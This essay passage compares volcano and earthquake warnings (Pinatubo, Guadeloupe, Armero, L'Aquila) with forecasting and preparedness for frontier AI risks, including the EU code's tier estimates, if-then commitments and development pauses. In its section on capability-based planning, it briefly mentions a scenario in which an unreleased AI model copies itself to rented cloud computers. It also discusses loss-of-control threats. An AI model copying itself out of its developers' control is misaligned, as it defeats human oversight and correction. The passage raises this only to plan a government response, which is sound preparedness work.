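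Hindsight makes this second judgement easier. Newhall says the magma could have stalled at any time up to the end of May. If it had, a stronger warning would have been a false alarm, and the director of PHIVOLCS might have lost his job. But preparing faster doesn't require a confident forecast. Officials could have tested their communications in May. They planned a test for June instead, but the volcano erupted before it could take place.

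### Alaska drops the dates

The Alaska Volcano Observatory has used alert levels both with and without time periods. *Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness* (Cameron, Prejean and colleagues, 2018) describes how the observatory invented a colour code during the Redoubt eruption of 1989–90, when a passenger jet flew into the ash, lost all four engines and landed safely with $80 million of damage. The early code was mainly about ash. Orange, for example, meant that ash was rising no higher than 25,000 feet. In 1997 the observatory broadened Yellow to include "eruption possible in the next few weeks". Since 2007 it has used an international aviation code together with the USGS's alert levels, without the earlier time periods or ash heights.

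The observatory often raises the colour to tell people about unrest, without expecting an eruption. The colour alone therefore doesn't show whether or when to expect one, so the written notices have to include that information. In March 2025, the observatory said in a written statement that an eruption at Spurr was likely within weeks or months.

### Choosing between the two

Officials have good reasons to want dates in the alert levels. At Pinatubo, the civil defence office and the military bases tied their contingency plans to the alert numbers, and each rise made them plan faster. Most people who talked to the scientists wanted a best guess, partly because they could not easily use an uncertain answer. After one television interview in May, officials told Newhall he had been too "wishy-washy", and colleagues told him he had been too optimistic about predicting an eruption.

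The misreadings are one argument against dates, although removing the dates doesn't stop people from inventing them, as the radio announcer did. A stronger argument is that whoever writes a scale has to fix its dates before seeing the evidence. The "2 weeks" in Level 3 was chosen on 13 May and would have been the same on 5 June whatever the instruments showed that day. The problem is worse when many volcanoes share a scale, because run-ups to eruptions vary from hours to years and no single period could be right for all of them.

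Warnings also had to serve different needs in the two places. Most Alaskan eruptions are remote and mainly threaten aircraft, so pilots need to know what a volcano is doing now, which a colour code shows well. Around Pinatubo, tens of thousands of people had to leave on foot or find a lorry. When people need days to protect themselves, they also need a warning that gives some indication of time.

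Alert levels probably work best without dates, which can go in the accompanying statement. The level shows how serious the signs are and which plan to use, while the statement gives a probability and a range of dates that scientists can revise every week without redesigning the scale. The drawback is that many people will hear the level and never see the statement, so the statement has to be short enough for a radio announcer to read in full.

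### What AI developers have to estimate

AI has no shared alert scale, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does call for dates. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to sorting serious risks into tiers. For each risk with tiers, they must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They must justify the estimate and include its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate may be a time range or a probability distribution, and may draw on joint forecasts with other developers. The Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, for showing compliance with the EU's AI Act.

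This estimate concerns when a tier will be reached. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that such estimates let authorities plan their response in advance. But a developer can comply with the code without giving any probability. "Between 2027 and 2029" could mean that the developer is 50% sure or 95% sure, and it leaves out the chance that the tier is never reached. A probability distribution could cover this if it assigned some probability to "not before 2030", but the code leaves that choice to the developer. The estimate also covers only the developer's own models, not a rival's model or the date when attackers gain access.

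Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if they have reason to think that a framework no longer works. But at METR's doubling time of 131 days, AI time horizons grow about sevenfold in a year, so an estimate of when the next tier will arrive could be badly out of date before its first review.

The estimates go to the EU's AI Office with the full framework, and the public may see only a summary. OpenAI's public summary, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological weapons, and for loss of control, but gives no date or probability for any of them. The top cyber tier has almost the same wording as the Critical level that OpenAI found Astra had met in September. Zhang and colleagues explain that the code calls for at least one tier beyond what current models can do,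 but unless OpenAI adds a fourth cyber tier, it has no next tier whose arrival it could estimate.

Developers already have a place to put the answer. A template that METR (2025) released for them to copy has a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". They could also organise a joint forecast through the taskforce in which the code's signatories meet. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the taskforce's July 2026 meeting was about monitoring models after release, managing risks and copyright.

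### "May be reached" and "yellow lines"

Google's alert thresholds come closest to the wording of Pinatubo's Level 3. They flag that a critical level "may be reached" before the next full assessment. Like "possible within 2 weeks", this withdraws the assurance that the event won't happen in that period, but gives no probability. Its timing is vaguer, because full assessments have no fixed dates. Google does one before the first outside release of a new model, and again if a later version has changed enough to need it. An outsider who learned that a model had passed an alert threshold would not know whether the next assessment was six weeks or a year away.

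Other companies' wording has similar gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) noted that the fuller frameworks from five large American developers still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. The institute urged Anthropic, whose framework it considered comparatively detailed, to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

China's government has adopted the language of disaster warnings more openly than most. Zhang and colleagues recount that Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI, and that the national emergency plan that year listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidelines for generative AI services divide incidents into four levels of severity. These levels provide the kind of scale of size that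 Punongbayan and colleagues wanted more of, but they grade incidents rather than forecast them.

A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on development or release. The framework also recommends predicting a model's capabilities before building it. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, neither kind of line comes with a date or a probability. A model at a yellow line might reach the red one next month or never, so the yellow line conveys about as much as Alaska's Yellow has since 2007, but without the written notice that accompanies Alaska's alert.

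### A specimen alert

The European code allows a developer to state a probability, but none of these documents requires one. A better alert would need no new science. The sample alert below, dated 5 December 2026, uses the hazard from earlier (an open-weight model that solves AISI's hardest simulated network) and the same illustrative probabilities.

| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| Event | A developer releases an open-weight model that can complete the Zero Energy network. This alert does not forecast an attack. |
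| Whether | There is a 90% chance that this happens by the outer time limit. |
| When | If it happens, there is a 70% chance that it happens before 1 July 2027. Overall, there is a 63% chance that it happens before July and a 37% chance that it does not. |
| Outer time limit | 31 December 2027. If nobody has released such a model by then, this alert was a false alarm. Test results published up to 31 March 2028 will count. |
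| Evidence | For: two closed models solved the network in every completed run, and two recent open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. Against: the gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and may be longer for a test this hard. |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or within a week of any published test of an open-weight model on Zero Energy. The alert stays in force until a review changes it. |

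The event line comes first because Pinatubo's Level 5 covered both a harmless lava dome and a catastrophic eruption. The event line also keeps readers from mistaking the 90% for the chance of serious harm. An alert about a billion-dollar attack would need its own table. Based on the earlier illustrative event tree, the "whether" line in that table would be "probably between 0.5% and 5% within six months".

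The "when" line gives both the chance that the model appears before July and the chance that it does not. With both figures, a journalist will find it harder to write that experts expect the model by July, or to write in July that they were wrong. The dates follow from the "evidence" line. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, so a gap of 4 to 7 months would put a comparable open-weight model between January and April 2027. The 70% allows for a longer gap this time.

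The last sentence of the review line is a small version of Pinatubo's rules for lowering the alert level. Without it, readers who heard nothing by March might assume that the danger had passed. Someone could still add an alert level number at the top of the warning, so that a hospital or bank knows which of its plans to use, as long as the number has no date attached.

A radio announcer could read the first four lines in under a minute. The short version, "an open-weight model with this skill is possible within seven months", takes about five seconds, but it would be true whatever happened.

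## Deciding what to do before the date is known

A hospital's IT manager who reads an alert like that one still has to decide whether to spend money on it, and how soon. Volcanologists use a rule from economics for decisions of this kind. According to Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, the authorities should protect people when

P > C / L

Under the *cost-loss rule*, protection is worth buying whenever P is above C/L, where P is the probability of the event in a given period, C is the cost of protection over that period, and L is the loss it would avert. For example, if protection costs 10 and would avert a loss of 800, it is worth buying whenever P is above 10/800, or 1.25%.

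Marzocchi and Woo put the threshold for evacuating the area around Vesuvius at about 10%. Moving one person out for three months costs about 8,000 euros in lost output. They based the value of a life on an existing offer from the Italian authorities, who had offered families 30,000 euros, or about 8,600 euros a person, to leave the danger zone for good. A long-term resident has roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption, so the offer implies about 860,000 euros per life saved, which they rounded down to 800,000. They also estimated that about one evacuee in ten would owe their life to the evacuation, because an eruption would not reach the whole zone and some people would fail to get out in time. The evacuation would therefore avert a loss of about 80,000 euros per evacuee, and 8,000 divided by 80,000 is 10%.

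If officials always evacuated at exactly a 10% chance of eruption, nine in ten evacuations would be false alarms. Many scientists are uncomfortable with that rate. In simulated crises near Naples and Auckland, some volcanologists were inclined to wait until an eruption was fairly likely. Waiting protects a scientist's reputation, as Marzocchi and Woo observe, but a resident might find even a 5% chance intolerable.

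### Where timing enters

The 10% figure is for a three-month evacuation, or about 3.3% a month. It can't be used by officials who know only that an eruption is 10% likely at some point.

Temporary measures such as evacuations cost money and protect people only while they last, so whether they are worthwhile depends on the monthly hazard. An evacuation that costs 10 a month and would avert a loss of 800 is worth its cost only while the monthly hazard is above 1.25%.

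A lasting measure, such as a better evacuation road or stronger computer security, costs money mostly once and then goes on protecting people. If it takes b months to build, it pays when

p × (1 − F(b)) × L > cost

because 1 − F(b) is the share of events that would come after it is finished. Suppose that a lasting measure costs 60, takes six months to build and would also avert a loss of 800. The table applies both kinds of measure to two invented hazards. Each hazard, if it comes at all, is equally likely to come in any month of its period.

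| | Slow hazard | Fast hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it comes | 90% within ten years | 10% within four months |
| Monthly hazard at the start | 0.75% | 2.5% |
| Temporary measure, costing 10 a month | Not worth it yet | Worth it |
| Expected loss averted by the lasting measure, costing 60 | 684 | 0 |

Only the less likely event justifies an immediate evacuation. An evacuation of Rabaul that began with the unrest of 1983 would have had to last eleven years. The exact timing hardly matters for the lasting measure as long as there is time to build it, but the fast hazard is over before construction is finished. If the slow hazard's period were five years instead of ten, the expected loss averted would fall only from 684 to 648. Computer security becomes outdated faster than a road, so its real value would be lower.

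Evacuations also take time. *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* points out that where everyone can leave within hours, officials can wait until volcanologists are quite sure. Elsewhere they have to act some days ahead. Even when the hazard is already above the threshold, they may want to see the next scientific bulletin before ordering people out. Marzocchi and Woo also have a rule for this decision. When the threat is as likely to fall as to rise, officials should evacuate now if waiting would leave more than an extra 10% of the population in the danger zone when the volcano erupts. Around Naples, where traffic could block the roads, a delay of a day or two might have a large effect.

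Officials can also move people in stages, as they did at Pinatubo. Marzocchi and Woo would move people in poor health first, because more of them would die if they stayed, so the threshold for moving them is lower.

### Guadeloupe, 1976

La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, normally had about 15 recorded earthquakes a month. By the spring of 1976 it had more than 600. After a steam explosion on 8 July, 25,000 people fled without an official order, and nearly all of them were home again within two weeks (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014, *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*).

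On 10 August John Tomblin, who later suggested the alert scheme at Rabaul, put the chance that magma was present at 25%, and the chance of a large eruption if it was at 50%. Together these gave a 12.5% chance of a large eruption, just above Marzocchi and Woo's threshold for Vesuvius. The mistaken report of fresh glass in the ash followed. On 15 August Tomblin and two colleagues told officials that the process was irreversible, and the prefect, the French state's representative, ordered 73,600 people to leave. The next day, six days after Tomblin's estimate, the prefect put the probability that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

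The volcano produced 26 steam explosions over nine months, but no magma erupted and nobody died. The authorities let people return during the day from September, reopened some districts in October and ended the evacuation on 15 December. Gottsmann, Komorowski and Barclay (2017), in *Volcanic Unrest and Pre-eruptive Processes*, estimate the total cost at about US$340 million, or around 60% of the island's yearly output. They attribute 90% of it, roughly US$300 million, to the evacuation and the economic recovery.

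Gordon Woo nevertheless thought the evacuation was defensible. In *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, Woo (2008) weighs the expense of moving people against the deaths that could follow if they stay. Gottsmann and colleagues quote his point that if a major eruption had come, the Guadeloupe evacuation would have saved the lives of a substantial share of the evacuees.

A rough calculation gives this argument some support. Suppose one evacuee in ten would have died, as in the Vesuvius example. With a 12.5% chance of a major eruption, the evacuation would save 920 lives on average, at about $1.2 million each in 2016 money. That is somewhat more than Marzocchi and Woo's 800,000 euros, so the decision would have been close. But Hincks and colleagues later built a model from the judgements of seven volcanologists and the observations available in 1976. As of 31 August, it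 gave a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption and a 50% chance of none. At 40%, the cost per life falls below $400,000, and the evacuation looks well worth the money.

The start of the evacuation is easier to defend than its length. It cost about US$75 million a month, so continuing it needed a new justification every month. In mid-September, scientists still considered major events likely within weeks or months, according to an official report. But within days, one laboratory had found no fresh glass in the July ash and another had found no new magmatic gas. An international committee did not recommend a full return until mid-November.

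### Armero, 1985

Nevado del Ruiz is an ice-capped volcano in Colombia. An eruption can melt the ice and send mudflows down its valleys. Armero, a town of about 30,000 people, stood on the deposits of an 1845 mudflow. In 1985 scientists had a hazard map that showed the danger.

The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) reconstructs the events of 13 November. The volcano threw up a column of ash at about 3 p.m. A regional emergency committee met from 5 to 7 p.m. and named Armero among the towns that should prepare to evacuate. The Red Cross reportedly ordered an evacuation at about 7.30 p.m., but the investigators found no reports of a systematic effort to warn residents. Radio announcers and a priest had urged people to stay calm. The main eruption began just after 9 p.m., during a storm that kept cutting off the electricity, and the regional civil defence director could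 not reach Armero by radio. The mud arrived some time after 11 p.m. and killed an estimated 22,000 people. Local officials may have had as much as an hour and three-quarters to sound a general alarm, and many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour.

Barry Voight, the geologist who proposed the failure forecast method, blamed human error. Florida International University (FIU) quotes him as writing that the authorities were unwilling to bear the costs of an early evacuation or a false alarm, and "delayed action to the last possible minute". There were other causes. The mayor apparently expected slow-moving mud that would leave plenty of time. The warning system was also unfinished, and officials had planned to meet on 15 November to decide how to pass a warning on to the public.

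Under the cost-loss rule, a short evacuation of Armero required little certainty. Marzocchi and Woo value a life at about 25 times a country's yearly output per person, and nearly three-quarters of Armero's residents died. If spending the night on the hills had cost each resident a day's income, the move would have been worthwhile at any probability of disaster above about 1 in 7,000. A month away would have required a monthly probability of about 0.5%. These figures count only lost income, so the true thresholds were higher, but even at ten times the cost, the threshold for one night would have been about 1 in 700. After ash had fallen on the town that afternoon, the danger was surely greater than that.

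### False alarms and the next warning

Officials have some reason to fear false alarms, because a false alarm can lead people to ignore the next warning. The rule so far leaves out this harm. In the earlier example, suppose that lost trust adds 6 to the loss from a month's evacuation with no eruption. The monthly hazard that justifies evacuating then rises from 1.25% to about 2%.

Researchers disagree about how much false alarms reduce trust. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to salt icy roads, with advice from a decision aid. Participants followed the advice less often and trusted it less when 68% of the aid's recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were. The researchers called the effect moderate.

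Tornado warnings provide evidence from outside the laboratory. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that about three-quarters of those in the United States were false alarms over a recent five-year period. People in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to protect themselves, even though their impressions of how common false alarms were did not match the actual rates. The paper also cites an analysis that linked high false-alarm rates to a 29–40% higher likelihood of deaths and injuries, but much of the earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) also found none in the south-eastern United States, where people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

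Taking shelter from a tornado is much less of a burden than evacuating. *Behavioral Fatigue* notes many reports of people who died because they had stopped complying after several unnecessary evacuations. Exhaustion, rather than disbelief in the warnings, may explain some of this, since evacuating is very tiring.

People can resent a false alarm for decades and still respond to the next warning. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) reports that many people on Guadeloupe still think officials exaggerated the risk for political reasons. Yet when researchers held interviews and role-playing games with people who now live near the volcano, they found that residents would prepare to leave mainly based on what the observatory told them. Gottsmann and colleagues even expect some to leave before any official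 order.

Long evacuations can also break down while the danger remains. At Tungurahua in Ecuador in 1999, the authorities ordered people to leave, but the eruption developed more slowly than expected. Residents under severe economic pressure forced their way back, and the authorities abandoned the order.

Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, tested forecasting models on past data from several volcanoes. They estimated that acting on the forecasts would have reduced losses by 30–90%, despite many false alarms. At Ontake in Japan, the reduction would have been about 90% even with 40 false alarms for a single eruption, because closing hiking trails costs little compared with 63 deaths. This estimate assumes that hikers would have obeyed the last closure as readily as the first, and Ardid and colleagues argue for more cautious thresholds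 only if public trust can be maintained.

The evidence suggests the effect is real but probably modest. That is a good reason to use cheap, short measures where possible and to explain each false alarm afterwards, but it does not justify waiting for near certainty when thousands of people could die.

### Preparing for AI without a date

Several proposals for AI do not require forecasting a date, and the best known are capability thresholds. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes them as part of *if-then commitments*, in which a developer chooses measures in advance and takes them if a model crosses a threshold, "without needing to predict when". Anthropic followed this pattern in 2025 when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

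A developer that uses a trigger instead of a date still needs a margin that leaves time to build the safeguards, and setting that margin requires at least a rough idea of how fast models are improving. Mengesha and colleagues point to other weaknesses. There is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold, and without outside enforcement, commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint.

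For governments, Mengesha and colleagues propose *capability-based planning*, a method from defence and homeland security. Here "capability" means something a government can do in an emergency, such as shutting down a data centre, not something an AI model can do. They object that ordinary planning prepares for the risks that look most likely. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for COVID-19's spread by people without symptoms. Britain's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or judged less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year.

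A planner using the new method starts with widely varied scenarios and works out what the government would have to do in each. In one, an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would detect this, which agency would take charge and what legal powers stopping it would require, even if they don't know how likely it is or when it might happen. The planner gives priority to government abilities that would help in many scenarios, or that nothing else could replace in the worst ones.

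In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues considered four threats: cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. They listed 65 government capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried. In most cases, a government could not provide the capability in time without preparing beforehand. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, so lacking just one could ruin the response.

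The rankings are tentative, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. The method still requires judgements about probability, because somebody has to choose the scenarios, and counting them equally is also a guess about how much each matters. But a rough guess is probably good enough for cheap preparations that remain useful for years.

### A wait between models

Slowing AI development costs much more than drawing up emergency plans. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow the improvement of their models, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that risk prevention needed time to keep up (Amodei, 2026).

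In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI building better AI. According to the details quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a developer with a significantly more capable new model would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has said it will experiment with a 14-day version on its own models.

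Each new model triggers the wait, so nobody has to forecast when AI research will become dangerous. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, modelled a 60-to-90-day wait that began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. In the median case, it delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Amodei's version covers only much stronger models, so it would probably gain less time. In Lifland's modelling, a 14-day wait delayed the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. He estimated that Anthropic's decision to postpone one pretraining run by six weeks gained only two or three days because other research would continue, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

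Critics who want a full stop find these delays far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down a little when the only safe choice is to stop.

Like an evacuation, a pause in AI development costs more the longer it lasts. At 10 a month, a pause that starts a year before the monthly hazard reaches the threshold has cost 120 by the time it does. But an evacuation protects people even if the volcano erupts, whereas a pause mostly postpones the danger. If nothing has improved when development resumes, the same hazard returns a few months later. Suppose a three-month pause costs 30 and the possible harm is 800. Unless the delay is valuable in itself, the work done during the pause must reduce the chance of harm by at least 30/800, or 3.75 percentage points,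 to be worthwhile. Researchers might achieve more in three months once they have the dangerous models to study, which is a reason to save a pause for later, although nobody may recognise the right moment until it has passed.

The table sorts the main measures by how much decision-makers need to know about timing, starting with the least:

| Measure | What decision-makers need to know about when |
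|---|---|
| Deciding which agency takes charge in an AI emergency, and with what powers | Almost nothing |
| A 60-to-90-day wait after each much stronger model | No date for the harm, but how much safety work fits into the wait |
| If-then commitments | No date, but how far models may advance while the developer builds safeguards |
| Better security for AI models, and repairs to software | Whether the work can be finished before the event |
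| A general pause in AI development | The monthly hazard, and how much safer each month of delay makes AI |
| Disconnecting a hospital's systems from the internet | The monthly hazard, or even the daily one |

### The case against acting early

Early action can protect against the wrong thing, as Britain's influenza plans did. It also gives up the chance to learn more first. In 2026, OpenAI needed only 25 days of further work to establish that Astra had crossed the company's Critical threshold. If Astra had not crossed it, a more expensive response during those days would have been wasted. For volcanoes, Marzocchi and Woo propose starting with inexpensive steps while the probability is low, such as putting the emergency services on alert, and leaving the expensive ones until the evidence is stronger.

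Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If his forecast is even partly right, a long pause would mean the deaths of patients who would otherwise have lived, as well as lost revenue for developers. Raising C in the cost-loss rule can account for this, but nobody has a good estimate of how much to raise it.

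A pause is also less valuable if rivals don't join it. Suppose that a three-month pause by every developer would reduce the chance of harm by 5 percentage points. With a possible loss of 800, that reduction is worth 40, more than the 30 lost by pausing. If half of the reduction depends on rivals who don't pause, the pause is worth only 20, less than the 30 lost. It could even increase the danger if a less careful developer took the lead.

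This is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a general pause. He considers it infeasible as well as undesirable, and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also believes developers can make AI safe, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Lifland is just as concerned about rivals, but he would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China would allow. They therefore disagree about how long safety work will take and how much it depends on a deal with China, and a more accurate forecast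 of when dangerous AI will arrive would not settle either question.

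## Avoiding false reassurance: L'Aquila and who is answerable

After a strong tremor, many people in L'Aquila, a medieval town of about 70,000 in central Italy, used to leave their houses and spend the night in a car or a square for safety. In the spring of 2009 some of them stayed indoors, partly because an official had said on television that there was no danger. The earthquake of 6 April killed 309 people, and the trials that followed were about who was answerable for that reassurance.

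### Three months of tremors

Small earthquakes had been shaking the area since the winter. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, had built detectors and was using them to measure radon, a radioactive gas that strained rock can release. In late March he warned that a damaging earthquake was about to strike Sulmona, some 50 kilometres away. People drove around in vans with loudspeakers telling residents to leave, but the earthquake did not come, and the authorities accused him of spreading alarm. An international commission later found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the earthquake that did come.

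On 30 March, L'Aquila had its strongest tremor so far, of about magnitude 4. Guido Bertolaso, head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, sent a group of experts to meet there the next day. In a phone call that police happened to be recording, he described the meeting as more of a "media operation", meant to calm people. The seven who attended were scientists, engineers and officials connected with the national commission on major risks.

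Accounts differ on what the scientists concluded. Science Chronicle (2016) reports that they clearly raised the possibility of a major earthquake but never called it certain. According to *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, the committee declared that there was no scientific evidence the tremors could lead to one. The minutes can be read either way. They record Enzo Boschi, the head of the national geophysics institute, as saying that a repeat of the town's 1703 disaster was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out.

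Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, was much less careful. He told a television interviewer that, according to the scientific community, there was no danger because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. He called the situation favourable and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. He recorded the interview before the meeting, so he can't have been summarising it, but nobody at the meeting publicly corrected him afterwards.

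Late on 5 April another tremor shook the town. Some families who would once have gone outside stayed in bed. The main earthquake, of magnitude 6.3, struck at 3.32 a.m. Besides those it killed, it injured more than 1,500 people and left over 66,000 homeless.

### What the courts decided

In October 2012, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. The case concerned 29 of the 309 people who died. In Billi's view, those 29 had stayed indoors because of the reassurance.

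The Conversation explained that Italy convicted the seven L'Aquila defendants for giving "inaccurate, incomplete and contradictory information" about the danger, not for failing to forecast the earthquake or advise an evacuation. Many newspapers had reported that scientists were convicted for failing to predict the earthquake. A journalist who had covered the story for *Nature* complained about this the next day in Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake*. When the judge, Billi, published his reasons, Physics Today's *Judge explains verdict in L'Aquila earthquake trial* (2013) reported that he accepted that no one could have predicted the earthquake.

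The verdict may still be wrong even after the story is corrected. Billi blamed the experts both for a "superficial, approximate and generic" analysis and for reassuring the public. These are separate faults, because a scientist can analyse a risk badly without reassuring anybody, and an official can make a misleading broadcast from a sound analysis.

In November 2014, three appeal judges concluded that six of the seven defendants had committed no crime, Mackinnon (2014) reported in *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case*. They held only De Bernardinis responsible, tracing the reassurance to his interview. *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six* gives his reduced sentence as two years. Italy's highest court confirmed the outcome a year later, and ZME Science (2015) reported that most of the defendants had been cleared.

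Italian courts convicted an official for encouraging people to stay at home, but in civil cases they have also faulted victims for staying there. In 2022, a judge in L'Aquila assigned victims 30% of the blame for their deaths in a collapsed apartment block, because they had stayed inside after the evening's tremors. In 2024, an appeal court rejected compensation claims from seven students' families, who had blamed the official reassurances for the deaths.

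### How "we cannot say when" became "no danger"

Giuliani had claimed to know when an earthquake would come. The right reply was that nobody could know that, which leaves the whether-question open. De Bernardinis answered the whether-question too, with a no. (The 1990 memo about Pinatubo made a similar leap, from seeing no signs of an eruption to ruling out a volcanic cause.)

His physical explanation was also wrong. Each whole step up in magnitude releases about 32 times as much energy, so it would take roughly 2,800 tremors of magnitude 4 to match one of magnitude 6.3, and L'Aquila had had about one. Small earthquakes do not use up the energy available for a large one. They make a large one somewhat more likely, because earthquakes tend to cluster.

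The most tempting mistake was to treat a small probability as zero. Jordan (2010), in *Prospects for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, notes that recent seismic activity can sometimes raise the short-term probability of an earthquake to between 100 and 1,000 times its long-term value. Suppose a destructive earthquake strikes a town once in 300 years on average. In an ordinary week the chance is about 1 in 15,600, or 0.006%. A swarm that raises it a hundredfold brings it to 0.6%. An official could then truthfully say that there was a 99.4% chance of no destructive earthquake that week, or that the week was 100 times as dangerous as usual. People need both figures rather than an assurance of "no danger."

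A 0.6% chance per week would not justify evacuating the town. It comes to about 0.09% a night, and the earthquake killed roughly 0.4% of the population. Using Marzocchi and Woo's value for a life, about 25 years of output per person, a night outdoors would be worth only about 4% of a day's income to the average resident. But it would be worth about 80% of a day's income to someone in a weak stone house who had a one-in-ten chance of dying if the earthquake struck, which is plausibly enough to justify a bad night in the car. People in such houses had the most to gain from hearing the number, because the sensible choice depended on the house.

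Billi also faulted the experts for overlooking a 1995 paper that, according to Science Chronicle, had forecast a major earthquake at L'Aquila by 2015 as certain. No such forecast deserves complete certainty, but this one did address whether an earthquake would happen and gave a latest date for it. Taken at face value, with under seven years left and every week equally likely, it implied a chance of about 0.3% for the first week of April. Even a forecaster who was sure the earthquake would happen would have had to give that week a very low probability.

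### Forecasting without predicting

After the earthquake, the Italian government asked for advice on how to use such probabilities. Bertolaso appointed ten scientists from nine countries to the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, chaired by the American seismologist Thomas Jordan. The commission was asked to report on what was known about short-term forecasting and to recommend how to use possible signs of a large earthquake, according to its *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009).

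*Operational earthquake forecasting* means publishing regularly updated probabilities of earthquakes, based mainly on recent seismic activity. Many of the models treat every earthquake as a possible trigger of others. In a simplified form,

expected earthquakes per day = background rate + sum over past earthquakes of k × 10^M / (t + c)

where M is a past earthquake's magnitude, t is the number of days since it happened, and k and c are constants that seismologists fit to past data. A tremor of magnitude 4 therefore counts ten times as much as one of magnitude 3, and its influence fades over days and weeks. The model also uses the fact that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. If small earthquakes are a hundred times as frequent as usual and this proportion holds, the chance of a large one is also about a hundred times its usual value.

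*Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the commission's full report, recommended tying alert levels to probability thresholds set by an objective analysis of costs and benefits. It said the analysis should include less tangible benefits too, such as helping people prepare psychologically. This is close to the cost-loss rule, but with the thresholds agreed before a crisis, when nobody is under pressure to calm the public.

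Some seismologists have objected that rigorous tests should first show that a forecasting tool can anticipate large earthquakes. This is hard because large earthquakes are rare and the models have succeeded mostly with aftershocks. Others think preparedness shouldn't rise and fall from week to week, because a strong building protects people at any hour. And nearly all alerts issued at a weekly chance of 1% would be false alarms.

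All three objections have some force, but they are better arguments against ordering evacuations at 1% than against publishing the 1%. If officials say nothing during a swarm, people will still look for a forecast, and in L'Aquila they found Giuliani's. Publishing every week, even in quiet times, would also show residents what a normal figure looks like. According to *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts* (2024), setting up such a system still involves several difficult choices, including who should see the results. Italy built its system to inform the Civil Protection Department, not the public.

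### Scientists state, officials decide

After L'Aquila, many scientists concluded that scientists should state the probability, and that elected or appointed officials should weigh it against the drawbacks of acting and decide what to do. Officials have the authority to close a school or move a town, and voters can remove them. Scientists who also have to decide may skew the probability to support the action they prefer or to create the mood their hosts want. The appeal court's judgment fits this division, because the court did not hold the six scientists responsible for what an official told the public.

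The division of roles is not clear-cut, because choosing the event and the outer time limit involves a judgement about which losses matter, as does choosing between "unlikely" and "100 times as likely as usual". Keeping the roles separate can also take too long in an emergency. At Pinatubo, scientists recommended evacuation zones themselves, and more people would probably have died if they had waited for officials to work out the zones from an event tree.

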